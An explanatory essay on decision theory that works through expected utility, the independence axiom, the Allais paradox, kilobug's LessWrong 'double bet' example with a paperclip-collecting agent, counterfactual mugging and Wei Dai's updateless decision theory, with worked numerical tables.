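# Updateless decision theory and the double bet: can choosing a policy in advance avoid the cost of unresolved risk?

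## Choosing under risk when decisions come in stages

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. Its classical theories concern a single choice made at one moment, but real choices overlap. Suppose you have placed a bet and must decide whether to accept a second one before you learn the result of the first. You might accept readily if you knew you had won the first bet, but not dare to if you knew you had lost it.

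An agent in this position could instead choose in advance a policy, which is a rule that fixes an action for every observation the agent might make. Updateless decision theory recommends this, and a January 2012 post on LessWrong, an online discussion forum, raised the question of whether choosing a policy in advance removes the disadvantage of the unsettled bet. The answer depends on what the agent wants, its attitude to risk, and how its plans relate to its later choices. Decision theorists have fairly exact terms for all three.

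### Lotteries, utility and expected utility

Decision theorists describe a gamble as a lottery, a list of possible consequences with a probability attached to each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) has the example {$100, 0.5; $300, 0.3; $200, 0.2}, a ticket with an even chance of paying $100, a 30% chance of paying $300 and a 20% chance of paying $200. Its average payoff is $180. An agent may not care about money in proportion to its amount, though, so the theory works with utilities: numbers assigned to consequences so that the agent prefers the consequence with the higher number. The expected utility of a lottery L with consequences x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ is

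EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

According to expected utility theory, the prevailing account of how to choose means to one's ends, a rational agent ranks gambles by their expected utility.

The utilities come from the agent's own preferences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If we assign Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1, we can find Bangkok's utility by offering her a lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff and varying the chances until she is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If she is indifferent when Cardiff has a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. With 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would get 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.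 Utilities therefore have no natural zero or unit, but the relative sizes of the gaps between them reflect the traveller's preferences.

### Two kinds of risk aversion

The textbook chapter *Risk* gives the example of a ticket with an 80% chance of paying nothing and a 20% chance of paying £1,000. On average it pays £200, yet a cautious person might prefer £100 for sure. Expected utility theory can account for this preference. If £0, £100 and £1,000 have utilities 0, 1 and 4 for her, the ticket has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, against 1 for the sure £100. Her utility function is concave, meaning that each further pound adds less utility than the one before. Economists usually model risk aversion this way, as diminishing returns in money or goods.

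This account of caution is slightly odd, because people can love or hate gambles whether or not they have diminishing returns from money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between no cups and two. The first loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. The second enjoys several cups equally, but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a very large upside. Expected utility theory explains the first drinker's choice, because a second cup is worthless to her. If each cup is worth one unit of utility to the second drinker, both options have an expected utility of 1, so the theory requires her to be indifferent. Her preference for the certain cup shows an aversion to risk in utility itself, which is inconsistent with maximizing expected utility.

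A defender of the theory can reply that the second drinker is wrong about her own utilities, and that a concave function would reproduce her choice. That is true for one choice, but the economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that a concave function that accounts for mild caution over small bets at every level of wealth also implies absurd caution over large ones. If a person who maximizes expected utility would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 however rich or poor she was, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, no matter how large.

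### The independence axiom

The deeper conflict concerns one of the conditions on which expected utility theory rests. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit the expected utility formula, for some utility function, exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity that its rankings do not run in circles. Continuity means that if one lottery lies between two others in the agent's ranking, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as the middle one. The fourth is the independence axiom:

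For all lotteries L₁, L₂ and L₃, and every probability p greater than 0 and at most 1, the agent weakly prefers L₁ to L₂ if and only if it weakly prefers {L₁, p; L₃, 1 − p} to {L₂, p; L₃, 1 − p}.

("Weakly prefers" means "finds at least as good".) In words, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of them the agent prefers. For example, someone who prefers £100 for sure to a 20% chance of £1,000 must also prefer a 50% chance of £100 to a 10% chance of £1,000, because the second pair is the first pair mixed half and half with getting nothing.

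The French economist Maurice Allais found in the early 1950s that many people's choices violate the axiom, though it looks hard to deny when stated like this. *Risk* gives a compact version of his case. An urn holds 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue, and someone draws one ball. The first choice is between A, which pays £1,000 on green or blue, and B, which pays £1,200 on green only. The second choice is between C, which pays £1,000 whatever the colour, and D, which pays £1,000 on red, £1,200 on green and nothing on blue. Many people take B in the first choice, where they will probably get nothing anyway, and C in the second, where they can have £1,000 for certain.

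No utility function fits both choices. If the utility of £0 is 0, preferring B to A requires 0.19 × u(£1,200) to be greater than 0.20 × u(£1,000), and preferring C to D requires it to be smaller. The two preferences also violate independence. If the ball is not red, each choice is between £1,000 for sure and a 95% chance of £1,200. If the ball is red, both options in a choice pay the same amount, and the two choices differ only in that amount. The payoff on red is therefore the common third lottery, which the axiom says must not affect the agent's preference.

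One way to defend expected utility theory is to describe the outcomes more fully. Getting nothing from D, when you could have had £1,000 for certain, may come with regret that getting nothing from B does not. But the chapter describes a case in which nobody could feel regret, because the draw takes place after your death and the money goes to children who never learn of the gamble. You might still prefer B and C. A defender can go further and include "took a risk when a safe option was available" in the description of the outcome. This restores consistency, but the same move would excuse almost any pattern of choice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the worry that the theory's constraints then become trivial.

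### Learning between choices

When decisions come in stages, the agent may learn something between one choice and the next. *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility* (Sarin and Wakker, 1998) uses the example of a firm that first decides whether to make a product, then observes whether the unit cost is high or low, and then makes a marketing decision before knowing whether the market is big or small. The paper uses symbols for the quantities, but invented numbers make the example easier to follow. Suppose the firm starts with these probabilities: high cost and big market 0.1, high cost and small market 0.3, low cost and big market 0.4, low cost and small market 0.2.

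These four numbers are the firm's prior, the probabilities it holds before observing the cost. The conditional probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B. A high cost has probability 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, so the probability of a big market given a high cost is 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. Given a low cost, it is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. The firm updates if, after seeing a high cost, it replaces its prior with the probabilities conditional on that observation and uses them to choose.

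A decision tree shows the whole sequence. It starts on the left with a choice point, where the firm either makes the product or drops the idea for a utility of 0. Making the product leads to a chance point, where the cost turns out to be high (probability 0.4) or low (probability 0.6). In either case, the firm then reaches another choice point, where it can advertise or sell its stock to a wholesaler at a fixed price. Advertising leads to a final chance point, the size of the market. If the cost is high, suppose advertising has a utility of 8 in a big market and −4 in a small one, and the wholesaler's offer has a utility of 1. If the cost is low, suppose advertising has a utility of 12 in a big market and 0 in a small one, and the wholesaler's offer has a utility of 5.

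The firm could wait and choose an action at each decision point when it gets there. If the cost turns out high, advertising has an expected utility of 1/4 × 8 + 3/4 × (−4) = −1, so the firm goes to the wholesaler. If the cost turns out low, advertising has an expected utility of 2/3 × 12 = 8, so the firm advertises.

The other way is to choose a policy for the whole tree before anything happens. Sarin and Wakker call this a strategy, and compare it to a set of instructions that one could hand to an agent and that would tell him what to do at every choice point. Once the firm has decided to make the product, there are two possible observations and two actions after each, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 policies. The firm can rank them by the prior alone:

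| If the cost is high | If the cost is low | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Advertise | Advertise | 4.4 |
| Advertise | Wholesaler | 2.6 |
| Wholesaler | Advertise | 5.2 |
| Wholesaler | Wholesaler | 3.4 |

The number of policies grows quickly with the number of possible observations, and ten observations instead of two would give 1,024 policies. An agent that cannot observe anything has fewer policies to choose from. If the firm had to choose its marketing before it knew the cost, only the first and last rows would be available, and it could expect 4.4 at best. Someone who has to accept or decline a second bet before the first is settled is in much the same position.

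### Two conditions on plans and later choices

Under the best policy in the table, the firm does exactly what it would have done by waiting and updating. Dynamic consistency requires that an agent's later choices always agree, as the firm's do here, with the plan it judged best earlier. Sarin and Wakker define it by comparing two situations. In one, the agent makes each choice when it reaches that point. In the other, it must commit to a complete strategy before any uncertainty is resolved. The agent is dynamically consistent if it chooses the same in both.

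In decision theory, consequentialism is the rule that a choice depends only on what is still possible from that point on. It is distinct from the ethical doctrine of the same name. For the firm, it means that once the cost has turned out high, the choice between advertising and the wholesaler must not depend on what the firm would have earned had the cost been low. Replacing the 12, the 0 and the 5 on the low-cost branch with other numbers must not change the choice.

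An agent that maximizes expected utility and updates by conditional probability satisfies both conditions in a tree like this one. Under the prior, a policy's value is 0.4 times its value after a high cost plus 0.6 times its value after a low cost. The firm maximizes this sum by maximizing each part, which it can do either in advance or after learning the cost. Such an agent therefore gains nothing by choosing a policy beforehand instead of updating and then choosing. Policy choice can help with the unsettled bet only if the agent or the tree differs from those in this example.

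### Newcomb's problem

One such difference is whether the state of the world depends on the act chosen. The firm assumed that the size of the market does not depend on its marketing decision. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that the method requires this in general, since the states in a table of acts and states must be independent of the acts. Decision theorists disagree about what kind of independence this should be.

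Causal decision theorists evaluate an act only by what it would bring about, and they hold fixed whatever it cannot influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this dependence of outcomes on acts as "causal rather than merely evidential". Evidential decision theorists weigh each outcome by its probability conditional on the act, so they count it in an act's favour if the act is a sign of something good, even when the act does not cause that good.

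In most everyday choices the two theories agree. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, published a case where they disagree, which he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A being has set out two boxes, and you have every reason to trust its power to predict your choices. One box is open and contains $1,000, and the other is closed. You may take either the closed box alone or both boxes. If the being predicted that you would take only the closed box, it put $1,000,000 inside, and if it predicted that you would take both, it left the closed box empty. By the time you choose, the being has already made its prediction and either put the money in the box or left it empty.

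Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and treat dollars as utilities. An evidential theorist calculates that taking only the closed box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and that taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box. A causal theorist reasons that nothing she does now can change what is in the closed box. Whatever probability she gives to the million being there, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more, so she takes both. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

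The disagreement narrows if the agent can act before the predictor does. A causal theorist then also has reason to become someone who takes one box, because her disposition would help cause the prediction. Once the prediction is made, she should take both boxes according to the same theory. So in Newcomb's problem a causal theorist can judge one policy best at the outset and a different act best later, even though her utilities don't change and she isn't averse to risk.

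## The double bet and the cost of an unresolved gamble

The double bet comes from an argument on LessWrong about whether a rational agent can be averse to risk. In *risk aversion vs concave utility function*, a user called dvasya discussed an agent that collects paperclips and gets a utility of √p from owning p of them. Given a choice between 16.5 paperclips for certain and an even chance of 9 or 25, this agent takes the 16.5. The bet yields 17 paperclips on average, but its expected utility is (3 + 5)/2 = 4, while the utility of 16.5 paperclips is about 4.06. dvasya considered this choice perfectly rational, but thought it irrational for an agent to give up expected utility itself for the sake of certainty.

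In reply, kilobug (2012) argued in *Is risk aversion really irrational?* that even an agent that maximizes expected utility has a reason to be wary of gambles. Between accepting a bet and learning its result, the agent knows less about its own situation than if it had taken the safe option, so it may make worse choices. To show this, kilobug gave dvasya's utility function to Clippy, an imaginary paperclip collector with enough computing power to track any number of probabilities without effort.

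### Clippy's two bets

Clippy starts with 9 paperclips, so his utility is 3. The first bet, B1, is a coin flip that pays 18 paperclips on heads and nothing on tails. If he refuses it, he gets 7 paperclips for certain, for a total of 16 and a utility of 4. If he accepts, he ends up with either 9 or 27, and his expected utility is (3 + 5.20)/2 = 4.10, so he should accept if there is nothing else to consider.

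The second bet, B2, costs 9 paperclips to enter. Clippy then rolls a ten-sided die and wins 100 paperclips on a 1 or a 2. Whether he should enter depends on how many paperclips he already has:

| What happened with B1 | Paperclips | Utility if he declines B2 | Expected utility if he accepts B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He refused it | 16 | 4.00 | 4.19 |
| He accepted and lost | 9 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| He accepted and won | 27 | 5.20 | 5.57 |

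With only 9 paperclips, Clippy would have to stake all of them on a bet that he loses four times out of five, but with 16 or 27 he would still have some left if he lost.

In kilobug's first version of the story, Clippy sees the coin land before he has to decide on B2. He does best by accepting B1 and then accepting B2 only if he has won, for an expected utility of (3.00 + 5.57)/2 = 4.28. The post calls this version the "timeless double-bet" because no time passes between a bet and its result, which is unrelated to timeless decision theory.

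The second version is the double bet proper. Nobody flips the coin until the next day, and Clippy must answer B2 before then. (If he refuses B1, his 7 paperclips also arrive a day late, and he doesn't care about the wait as such.) If he accepts both bets, he has a 40% chance of ending with no paperclips, a 40% chance of 18, a 10% chance of 100 and a 10% chance of 118. His expected utility is

0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 4.24 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 10.86 = 3.78.

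This is less than the 4.10 he can expect from B1 alone, so once he has accepted B1 he should decline B2. He would accept B2 if he knew he had won B1, but he doesn't know whether he has.

### How much the delay costs

Suppose Clippy accepts B1 before he has heard of B2. He could expect 4.28 if he knew the result of the coin flip, but he can expect only 4.10 without knowing it. The difference, about 0.185 before rounding, is his information loss.

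If Clippy knows from the start that both offers are coming, he can refuse B1, take the 7 paperclips and accept B2, as kilobug recommends. This gives 0.8 × √7 + 0.2 × √107 = 4.19. In the comments on the post, a reader called mfb gave the same advice for a Clippy who has heard of both offers, and compared 4.19 with the 3.78 he gets by accepting both. Both figures are correct, but mfb was writing about the version without a delay, where Clippy can do better by accepting B1 and waiting to see whether he wins, which gives 4.28. The advice is right for the delayed version, but 3.78 is the wrong comparison there too, since a Clippy who had accepted B1 would decline B2 and expect 4.10.

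These differences are easier to judge in paperclips. For Clippy, an expected utility of 4.28 is equivalent to 18.3 guaranteed paperclips, and 4.19 is equivalent to 17.5. So the delay leaves him worse off by a little less than one paperclip if he plans for both bets, and by about one and a half if he hears of B2 too late.

The delay has a cost only because the result of B1 would change Clippy's answer to B2. If his utility were simply the number of his paperclips, B2 would be worth 0.2 × 100 − 9 = 11 paperclips to him whether he had won or lost B1. He would accept both bets, and the delay would make no difference to him. So kilobug goes too far in claiming that a gamble always has this cost. The cost can also arise without any concern about losing. In steven0461's example, someone likes soup and steak equally but prefers being sure of either one to a random choice between them, because she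 then knows whether to get a spoon or a knife.

Another reader, cousin_it, suggested that the post might come down to "risk aversion can help avoid gambler's ruin", but added that this summary might miss something. Gambler's ruin means losing everything and being unable to go on playing. That fits the 40% chance of having no paperclips, but not the cutlery example, because fetching the wrong cutlery doesn't ruin anyone.

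For people, kilobug thinks the most common case is one in which two losses together do much more than twice the harm of one. In the post's example, a young hunter-gatherer named Daneel tries an unknown fruit, reasoning that one day of sickness would not matter much. When he gets home, he finds a rival proposing to the woman he loves. He could challenge the rival to a fight and survive a beating, but perhaps not a beating and a poisoning together. He has to decide now whether to fight, though by the next day he would know whether the fruit was safe.

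### Harder calculations and missing knowledge

Kilobug's post contains two arguments, and only one applies to Clippy. The one that doesn't is that unresolved gambles make it harder to think. Someone with a lottery ticket who is deciding whether to repair a broken door has to consider that she may soon buy a new house. Every plan needs one version for winning and another for losing. This tires people and leads them to worse decisions, because their time and attention are limited.

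A commenter called Vaniver replied that an agent could count the effort of revising its plans as one of the consequences. If a gamble yields either nothing or 100 calories, and revising the plans burns 50, then the gamble is really between −50 and 50. kilobug objected that this would make the utility function depend on the procedure meant to maximize it, and that the calculation might never end. The difficulty disappears for an agent with unlimited resources, which is why the thought experiment gives Clippy so much computing power. But he still can't calculate how the coin will land.

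Economists also distinguish these two reasons for wanting to know early. Ergin and Sarver (2012), in *Hidden Actions and Preferences for Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, give the example of someone who may get a promotion and a large raise in several years. If she learns now that she will get it, she can start spending more by saving less or borrowing. If she doesn't know, spending more could leave her in debt. Like Clippy, she would act differently if she knew the result.

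In their other example, two students seeking school places each rank schools *a* and *b*. The first student has priority at *a* and the second at *b*. If the second student puts *b* first, the first student gets *a*, whatever her own ranking. If the second student puts *a* first, the first student gets whichever school she ranked higher. She can never gain by misreporting her preference, so learning the other student's ranking would not change what she ought to write. She may still want to see it, because comparing the schools is hard work that she could skip if she is going to get *a* anyway. Ergin and Sarver call this a wish to avoid contingent planning. Letting the students choose one after the other could help her, but running the procedure earlier would not.

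Choosing a policy in advance would not help her either, because a policy has to cover even the observations she never makes and so requires more contingent planning. If policy choice helps at all in the double bet, it can only help with the loss of knowledge.

Kilobug considers a solution close to policy choice, though the post doesn't use the term. Before accepting a bet, the agent would go through all the decisions that might come up before it learns the result, and weigh each by its probability. But some of those decisions would be about further bets, which the agent would have to evaluate in the same way, and kilobug suspects that this recursion might have no computable solution. The problem doesn't arise with two known bets, because Clippy can work out his best answer to B2 in each case and then decide about B1. In general, the recursion stops if there is a last decision, although there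 may be far too many cases for anyone to go through.

Since people cannot do the full calculation, kilobug suggests that they may reasonably mark down every risky option a little, and by more the longer they have to wait for the result. On this view, ordinary risk aversion is closer to a remedy than a bias. I think this is too generous. One anonymous reader pointed out that the penalty should also depend on how likely a relevant decision is to come up during the wait. If someone buys an expensive lottery ticket and learns the result within seconds, she has taken a large risk but had no time to make a bad decision because of it. People dislike such gambles too, and kilobug's argument cannot explain why.

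Later opportunities can even be a reason to take more risk. In an example by the reader Dmytry, you have $100, and tomorrow someone will offer you a 10% chance of a million dollars for a stake of $110. Today you can take a bet with even odds of winning $10 or losing $100. The bet is bad by itself, but you may have to take it if you can't get the missing $10 any other way. If tomorrow's stake is only $100, you should decline today's bet. Both bets pay out immediately, so the example doesn't depend on an unknown result. Judging today's offer as if nothing followed it would be a mistake, called myopic choice.

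### A trip to Ecuador, a laptop and a trip to Iceland

A year later the argument turned against expected utility theory itself. kilobug (2013), in *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information*, claimed that the cost of not knowing gives a rational agent good reason to violate the independence axiom. (VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern.)

Of the three possible gifts in the example, Kilobug likes a trip to Ecuador best, then a new laptop, then a trip to Iceland. Lottery D gives an even chance of Ecuador or the laptop, and lottery E gives an even chance of Ecuador or Iceland. The two differ only in that D has the laptop where E has Iceland, so by the independence axiom anyone who prefers the laptop to Iceland must prefer D to E. But someone who chooses E knows that she is going on a trip, so she can ask for time off work, buy a backpack and apply for a passport. She also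 knows that she won't be getting a laptop, so she can buy one herself. Someone who chooses D can't be sure that any of this makes sense, and for that reason a person who prefers the laptop to Iceland may still prefer E to D.

Two readers, Nisan and Benelliott, both replied that the axiom applies to outcomes, and that an outcome is a complete description of what happens to the agent. Nisan described outcomes as whole histories. A history in which you spend two months not knowing whether to pack and then go to Ecuador is different from one in which you spend two months preparing for a trip and then go there. D and E therefore have no part in common, and the axiom does not determine which to prefer.

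Benelliott listed the outcomes that the example had run together, which were each of the three gifts with and without preparation for a trip. The comment only put them in order, but we can invent utilities that fit that order:

| Gift | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | 6 | 10 |
| Laptop | 7 | 5 |
| Iceland | 2 | 6 |

Preparing makes either trip better but wastes time and money if the gift turns out to be a laptop. Under E, preparing gives (10 + 6)/2 = 8 and not preparing gives 4. Under D, preparing gives (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 and not preparing gives 6.5. Choosing E and preparing is therefore the best option under expected utility theory, as kilobug wanted.

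If you learned the result before having to prepare, you would prepare for Ecuador but not for the laptop, and D would be worth (10 + 7)/2 = 8.5. E would still be worth 8, because you would prepare in any case. Not knowing the result lowers the value of D by 1 and doesn't change the value of E, which is enough to reverse the preference.

Kilobug answered with an example. A trip around the world is worth $2,000 to you but requires $100 of paperwork, and a driving licence is worth $1,850, so you prefer the trip, which is worth $1,900 after the paperwork. Now suppose your grandmother will flip a coin to decide whether you or your sister gets the present, and you have to do the paperwork before she flips it. A half chance of the trip is worth $2,000/2 − $100 = $900, and a half chance of the licence is worth $925. You now prefer the chance of the licence, even though you would choose the trip if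 you were certain to get the present.

The two gambles differ in what happens if you lose, so this preference does not really violate independence. If you lose the coin flip, you have spent nothing on the licence but $100 on paperwork for the trip. If your grandmother flipped the coin first, you would pay for the paperwork only after winning, and the half chance of the trip would be worth $950. You would then prefer it to the half chance of the licence, as the axiom requires. The information loss is the $50 that the half chance of the trip loses in value when you have to pay before the flip.

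### Do finer outcomes save the axiom or empty it?

Kilobug thought such replies conceded the point. People choose between the options they are actually offered, such as a trip or a laptop, and an axiom that holds only after we split these options into many others does not hold for real choices. The number of cases also grows very quickly, because there are many degrees of preparation and any of them might interact with any other decision. A commenter called gwern agreed that this was a serious practical difficulty. But many problems are too hard to solve exactly, and this shows only that we need approximations, not that the axioms are false.

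Kilobug also raised a more interesting objection, that histories are always different. Suppose a lottery gives you either an apple or cholera. If you get the apple, you remember that you nearly got cholera, while someone who was simply given an apple has no such memory. If outcomes include everything in a history, no two lotteries ever share an outcome, and the axiom never applies.

Benelliott accepted this as strictly true and compared it to geometry. No line in the world is perfectly straight, but we can treat the edge of a desk as one that is. In the same way, we can usually ignore the memory of a lottery, because it has little effect on how much we enjoy the prize. But if there is a long wait before the draw, we should take into account the decisions we make during it. Kilobug eventually came to treat the axiom as an idealization, and asked how to measure the error it introduces. Benelliott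 had no general method, and thought the question was part of the larger problem of how we know our own utilities.

Nisan and Benelliott are right about the axiom. Their way of describing outcomes differs from adding "took a risk when a safe option was available" to an outcome, which could be used to justify almost any choice. You can describe an unused backpack or $100 spent on a passport without mentioning the lottery, and you would dislike either however it came about. The same outcome can appear in many different lotteries, so the axiom still restricts what you may choose. An outcome such as "an apple, knowing that I nearly got cholera" is much harder to find in other lotteries.

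Still, kilobug was right about how these choices look from outside. Someone who sees only that you prefer the trip to the licence, and a half chance of the licence to a half chance of the trip, will conclude that you violate independence, because they don't see the paperwork that explains your choice. Ergin and Sarver call an unobserved choice of this kind a hidden action, and show that a broad class of preferences about when to learn something can be explained as if people were taking a hidden action. Chew and Epstein (1989) mention a similar case, in which people's preferences over uncertain incomes derive from what they plan to consume. When they learn their income then generally matters, because learning earlier lets them plan better.

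None of this helps with the Allais paradox, which kilobug hoped to explain in the same way. Benelliott objected that certainty would be worth very little there, because the sure option probably provides it only a few seconds sooner than the others, with nothing else to decide in that time. The reply was that the paradox does not specify when the money arrives. That is fair, but the puzzle remains if we specify that the draw and the payment are immediate.

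Neither of kilobug's posts mentions updateless decision theory, but one comment on the 2013 post does, in a parenthesis. The commenter thought that the axioms were about bundles of goods, not histories, and that anyone who wanted to use histories should explain what a bundle of them would be. The comment suggests that an updateless agent might be thought of as having preferences over several histories at once, but it does not claim that such an agent would avoid the cost of an unresolved gamble.

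## How updateless and timeless decision theories choose

An updateless agent chooses the policy that is best according to its prior, and follows that policy whatever it observes. In most situations this leads to the same acts as updating, as it did for the firm deciding on its marketing. The acts can differ when what an agent would do after one observation affects what it receives after another.

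### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a situation of this kind. Omega, an honest being that can predict what you would do, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay the $100 after tails. You will never meet Omega again, and you get nothing for paying.

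If you had known about the game beforehand, you could have committed yourself to paying Omega. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if you refuse to pay. But you first hear of the game after the coin has landed, when it is too late for a contract.

If we treat dollars as utilities, the two possible policies compare like this before the toss:

| Policy | If heads | If tails | Expected utility by the prior |
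|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when Omega asks | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse when Omega asks | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the coin is flipped, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × (−$100) = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing tails. An agent that updates on seeing tails gives heads a probability of 0. It then values paying at −$100 and refusing at $0, so it refuses.

The firm could maximize its expected utility one branch at a time because its marketing in the high-cost branch didn't affect its profits in the low-cost branch. In counterfactual mugging, whether you get the $10,000 on heads depends on how you answer on tails, so if you look only at the tails branch, you see the cost of paying but not the benefit.

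Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. Suppose it predicts correctly with probability q, whichever policy you have. Paying is then worth 5,000q − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − q), since Omega sometimes rewards a refuser by mistake. Paying is better if q is greater than 0.505, which is only slightly more accurate than guessing.

According to LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory*, causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse to pay after tails, although both would have agreed to pay if asked early enough. A causal theorist agrees if asked before Omega examines her, because her commitment then helps to cause the prediction. After the examination she refuses, even if she doesn't yet know how the coin landed. An evidential theorist still agrees after the examination, because she treats her decision as evidence of what Omega has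 predicted, and refuses only once she knows that the coin landed tails.

The one exception is when Omega predicts by simulating you, since you might then wonder whether you are the simulation. If you are, your answer could bring about the $10,000 payment, so a causal or evidential theorist who takes this possibility seriously may pay too.

### Wei Dai's first version

Arbital, an online reference work, credits Nesov and Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, with jointly inventing updateless decision theory. The first description of it, in Dai (2009), *Towards a New Decision Theory*, treats the decision-maker as a computer program.

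The program has access to its own source code, S. Its input, X, is a string of bits containing all its memories and everything it has sensed, and its output, Y, is its decision. Dai treats the world as a program too. The world-program runs S as a subroutine wherever the agent makes a decision, so the output of S on input X affects everything the world-program does afterwards.

The output can also matter where S never runs. If the world contains different code that always gives the same output as S, and S returns Y on input X, that code must return Y too. Dai calls the results of this connection logical consequences. Omega's prediction in counterfactual mugging is an example, because Omega works out what S would return.

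The agent may not know which program describes its world, so Dai gives it a list of candidates, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. In the simplest case, what the agent wants to happen in one program doesn't depend on what happens in the others. Its preferences then consist of a prior probability for each program and a utility for each way that program could run. For every possible output Y, the agent considers how each program would run if S returned Y on input X. It multiplies the utility of each run by the program's probability, adds up the results, and returns the output with the highest total.

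Dai's general formula also covers preferences that link several programs. If E₁ is the full history of what happens when P₁ runs, E₂ the same for P₂, and so on, the agent returns the Y that maximizes

Σ P_Y(⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩) × U(⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩).

The sum runs over all combinations of histories. U is the utility of a combination, and P_Y is its probability if S returns Y on input X. The agent needs these probabilities even when it knows the programs exactly, because it may be unable to calculate everything they would do. Dai assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to provide them, and leaves open how one would work.

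The agent never updates its prior in this procedure. It uses the input X to identify which of its outputs it is now choosing, but not to change the probability of any program. The agent can ignore a program that never runs S on input X if nothing else in that program depends on what S would return.

Dai's program for counterfactual mugging swaps heads and tails but otherwise matches Nesov's case. The agent starts with $100. Using Nesov's labels, an agent that pays ends up with nothing after tails and $10,100 after heads, for an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses has $100 either way, so paying is again better by $4,950 on average.

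### How an updateless agent uses evidence

An agent that doesn't update can still respond to what it sees, because its policy can assign a different action to each observation. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent gives a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn, so it loses a lot if it was confident and wrong.

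Suppose the first ball is red. An updating agent reasons that four of the nine remaining balls are red and answers 4/9. An updateless agent considers all the orders in which the ten balls could have come out. Its answer after one red ball affects its score only in the orders that begin with red. The second ball is red in 4/9 of those, so the answer with the best average score is also 4/9.

The two methods agree here because the agent's answer matters only in worlds that fit what it has observed. In counterfactual mugging, the answer also matters in a world that the observation rules out.

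### Two copies that must disagree

In 2010 Dai found a case in which this procedure could go wrong. Omega has made a copy of you and numbered the two of you 1 and 2. Each of you must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. You each get $10 if you choose different options, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose you are number 1. To evaluate A, you have to know what S returns on input 2 if it returns A on input 1. It might return A on both. By symmetry, if it returned B on input 1, it would then also return B on input 2, so you would get nothing whatever you chose.

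The other possibility is that the outputs are always opposite, so that A on input 1 means B on input 2, and vice versa. Either option would then earn you $10, so you might as well choose A. But the other copy reasons the same way on input 2 and might as well choose A too, so you both end up with nothing.

The procedure can still succeed if the agent happens to believe that S returns B on input 2, whatever it returns on input 1, but nothing in the procedure guarantees this belief. The problem arises because the agent chooses one output at a time and has to guess the others, even though it chooses those too.

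Dai's solution was to have the agent put its input aside and choose a complete policy first. There are four policies in this case:

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies are equally good, so the agent has to break the tie. Both copies run the same code, so they break it the same way. If they pick the third policy, copy 1 looks up its input and chooses A, while copy 2 looks up its own and chooses B. Agents with different code might break the tie differently, and Dai did not claim to have solved the problem for them.

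LessWrong users call the 2009 version UDT 1.0 and the repaired version UDT 1.1. If w stands for a possible world, P(w) for its prior probability, and U(w, π) for the utility of what happens in w when the agent follows policy π, a UDT 1.1 agent chooses the policy π that maximizes

Σ P(w) × U(w, π).

The sum runs over all possible worlds. When the agent observes x, it takes the action that the chosen policy assigns to x. It uses the observation only to look up this action, not to update its prior.

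*Updateless Decision Theory* gives another example in which a UDT 1.0 agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and lets it ask for either $10 or $20. The agent receives the money only if a simulation shows that it would have asked for the same amount if the coin had landed the other way.

Suppose the agent sees heads and treats its answer after tails as a separate fact that it doesn't control. If it thinks it has only a one in four chance of asking for $20 after tails, asking for $20 now is worth 0.25 × $20 = $5, and asking for $10 is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50. So it asks for $10, and it would do the same after tails for the same reason. It could have had $20 in either case. A UDT 1.1 agent compares whole policies and finds that asking for $20 after both results is best.

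### Timeless decision theory

When Dai wrote the 2009 post, LessWrong users were already discussing an unpublished theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Dai saw little hope that it would appear soon, and tried to combine the ideas he had seen on the forum into an alternative. Yudkowsky presented his theory in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010).

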